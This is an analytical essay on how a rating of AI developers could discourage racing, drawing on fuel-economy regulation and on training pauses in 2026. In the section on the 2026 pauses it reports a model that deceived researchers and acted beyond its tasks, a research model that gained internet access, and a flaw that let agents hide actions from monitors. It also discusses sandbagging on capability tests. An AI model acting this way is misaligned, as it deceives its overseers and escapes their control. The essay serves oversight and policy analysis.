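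Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone who has an illness, not only those who have an operation. A rater who looks only at released models has the same problem as the two states, because companies choose which models to release. The equivalent solution is to count every large training run, whether or not the company releases the model.

### Cars that gained weight

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, studied Japan's fuel-economy standard, which is lower for heavier cars and drops in steps at set weights. A carmaker can therefore make compliance easier by improving a car's engine or by adding just enough weight to reach the next step.

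Carmakers did add weight. At each threshold, Ito and Sallee found more than twice as many models as at nearby weights. When the government introduced new thresholds in 2009, the clusters moved to the new weights. Ito and Sallee estimate that, in response to the policy, carmakers made 10% of vehicles heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people in a crash. A rough calculation, based mainly on the extra deaths, gives a loss of around $1 billion a year.

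A rating that demands stronger safeguards from more capable models would give AI developers an incentive to understate capability to avoid a harder standard, much as carmakers added weight to qualify for an easier one. Replacing the steps with a smooth scale would remove the clusters but not the incentive.

Such standards can still be worthwhile. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based standard was more efficient than a single standard for all cars when companies couldn't trade compliance, because it spread the costs more evenly. A rater could likewise decide that matching safeguards to danger is worth some sandbagging, especially if outside testers can catch most of it.

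### Five designs

A rater could try to discourage acceleration in at least five ways. The table compares their effects on the ways a penalty can backfire.

| Design | Late release and internal use | Hidden or weakened results | Refusal to cooperate | Lead passes to a careless rival | Reward for running close behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduct points for leading the frontier | Encourages it | Encourages it | Encourages it | Likely if the leader slows down | Yes |
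| Cap the grade unless safeguards match capability | Encourages it unless the cap covers internal models | Encourages it near each threshold | Discourages it if silence also triggers the cap | Less likely, since the leader can improve its safeguards instead | No |
| Credit verified pauses | A late release can pass for a pause | Little effect | Discourages it | Possible if one company pauses alone | Yes, since the runner-up can catch up |
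| Credit binding commitments to slow down if rivals do | Encourages it once the slowdown starts | Encourages it once the slowdown starts | Discourages it | Unlikely, since nobody slows down alone | No |
| Grade support for rules that bind everyone | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Unlikely if the rules cover all serious rivals | No |

Grading support for common rules looks like the best option in the table, but a company can offer support without giving up much. It can endorse a law that it expects to fail, or one that mainly burdens its smaller rivals. It can also make a conditional commitment that will probably never bind it, such as a promise to slow down once every developer in the world does. The rater would need to judge how likely the condition is to be met, and who decides whether it has been.

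### The 2026 pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic held back training or releases several times in 2026, which makes it possible to try the designs on real cases.

| Company and time | What it held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach, and early signs that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity |
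| Anthropic, summer | Its higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Breaches during its cybersecurity tests |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | Behaviour in internal tests |
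| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard, not an incident |

Deducting points for leading would have rewarded OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, whether or not the company slowed anything else. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and act beyond its assigned tasks. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization".

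Either way, cancelling the launch was good practice, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI developed AI more slowly. In October, the company released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also meets the Critical threshold (Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026)). GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months after OpenAI shelved its predecessor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites both the company's training pauses and the shelved model as examples of pacing. A rater should assess the two separately, because only a training pause directly delays the next model.

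A cap on the grade would have depended on whether OpenAI's safeguards suited a model at the Critical level. OpenAI's own rule halts development at that level only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, which is easier than showing that they work. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI said in October that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. A strict cap would keep OpenAI's grade down until they had verified the fixes.

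A simple **credit for pauses** would partly reward OpenAI and Anthropic for losing control of their models, because both of OpenAI's training pauses and Anthropic's summer pause followed incidents. Suppose a rater deducts 0.1 points for an incident and adds 0.1 for each week of pausing. A company that loses control of a model and then pauses for two weeks gains 0.1 points overall, while a rival that contained its models has no reason to pause and gains nothing.

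Giving no credit for a pause after an incident would also be a mistake, because a company that has had an incident should pause. The rater could treat the pause as part of the company's response, which can reduce the deduction for the incident but never cancel it. Full credit would go only to a pause without an incident, or to one triggered by a danger threshold the company had published beforehand.

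Anthropic's latest delay is the best candidate for full credit. Amodei announced it on 30 November in a sequel to his September essay on pacing (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, by six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said this would give the company time to improve its security and its models' alignment. He called the delay substantial because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and said Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

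The company has also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some of the lost time.

The company chose the original November date itself and disclosed it only when announcing the delay. A rater should therefore see planned training dates before anyone has a reason to change them. Before giving credit for a delay, the rater should also check whether the company used less computing power for research overall or just used it for other experiments. METR's staff inside Anthropic could in principle do both.

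A company that really pauses can still move fast over the year as a whole. Suppose Anthropic keeps up the doubled pace that METR estimated. Even if the six-week delay stopped all progress, Anthropic would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it previously made in 92. A rater who credited the pause but ignored the pace would give a fast company that paused better marks than a slow one that never did.

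Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, though one day's trading isn't enough to tell why. If this happens again, companies deciding whether to pause may fear their shareholders less than their rivals.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The 1,171 employees of frontier developers who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July were mainly concerned about rivals. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask for a pause, but they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and that the signatories disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do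 more harm than good, but prefers a planned approach to a panicked one.

A rating could give a company a little credit for these signatures as evidence of what its staff believe, but the employees signed the letter as individuals, and it doesn't commit their employers to anything.

The companies' leaders went further on 12 September, when the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei's essay that day proposed common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, to be agreed with the help of democratic governments. He committed Anthropic to only one step immediately and alone, which was the access for outside evaluators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Neither he nor Altman made a binding promise to slow down if the other did, so a rater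 looking for conditional commitments would have found nothing to credit.

Such promises may be illegal, which is one reason for caution. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as a restriction on output, which antitrust law generally forbids. Existing exemptions for joint research offer only partial protection.

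Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in September, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. These are only allegations, but a rating that required companies to promise publicly that they would slow down together could add to their legal risk.

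Support for legislation avoids much of that risk, because a government would then set the limit. Amodei's November essay calls for mandatory outside testing and a law that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Such a law would make the condition behind the grade cap a legal requirement. These proposals are specific enough that a rater could check whether Anthropic's lobbyists argue for them when Congress drafts a bill, and whether the company still supports them if they would delay its own next model.

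A rater should judge how a company argues as well as whether it supports a particular bill. Otherwise a company with good reasons to think a bill is badly designed would lose marks for saying so, and the rating would measure agreement with the rater's politics.

### What survives, and what a rating can't do alone

The deduction for leading fails even with perfect information, because an accurate measure of the lead would still reward the runner-up. The grade cap is much better, provided that evaluators can test a company's strongest internal model and check whether it is sandbagging. They could check by briefly training the model on the tested skill, which can bring out abilities it wasn't showing. Credit for pauses is worth keeping if evaluators can see training plans and computing records, and if a company always loses more points for an incident than it regains by pausing. Conditional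 commitments could be the most useful option, but only once companies can make them legally and somebody can verify that each company has slowed down.

An index that relies on public evidence can't do most of this. But it could cap the grade of any company that refuses outside testing, grade lobbying records, and describe pauses without awarding points for them.

Even a well-designed rating cannot make a company accept an evaluator or stop a developer that doesn't care about its grade. A report described by Fudan University argues that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a verified pause by leading laboratories in several countries. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee and co-founder of the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier,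 not just ad hoc decisions".

A national law could provide this for the companies it covers. The usual objection is that China would then catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. This is plausible for companies that follow closely behind, but the argument gets weaker as Chinese developers depend more on their own research.

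The American government has so far preferred a voluntary accord. The six companies that signed it agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by the end of January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). None of the milestones the White House announced limits how fast a company may develop AI.
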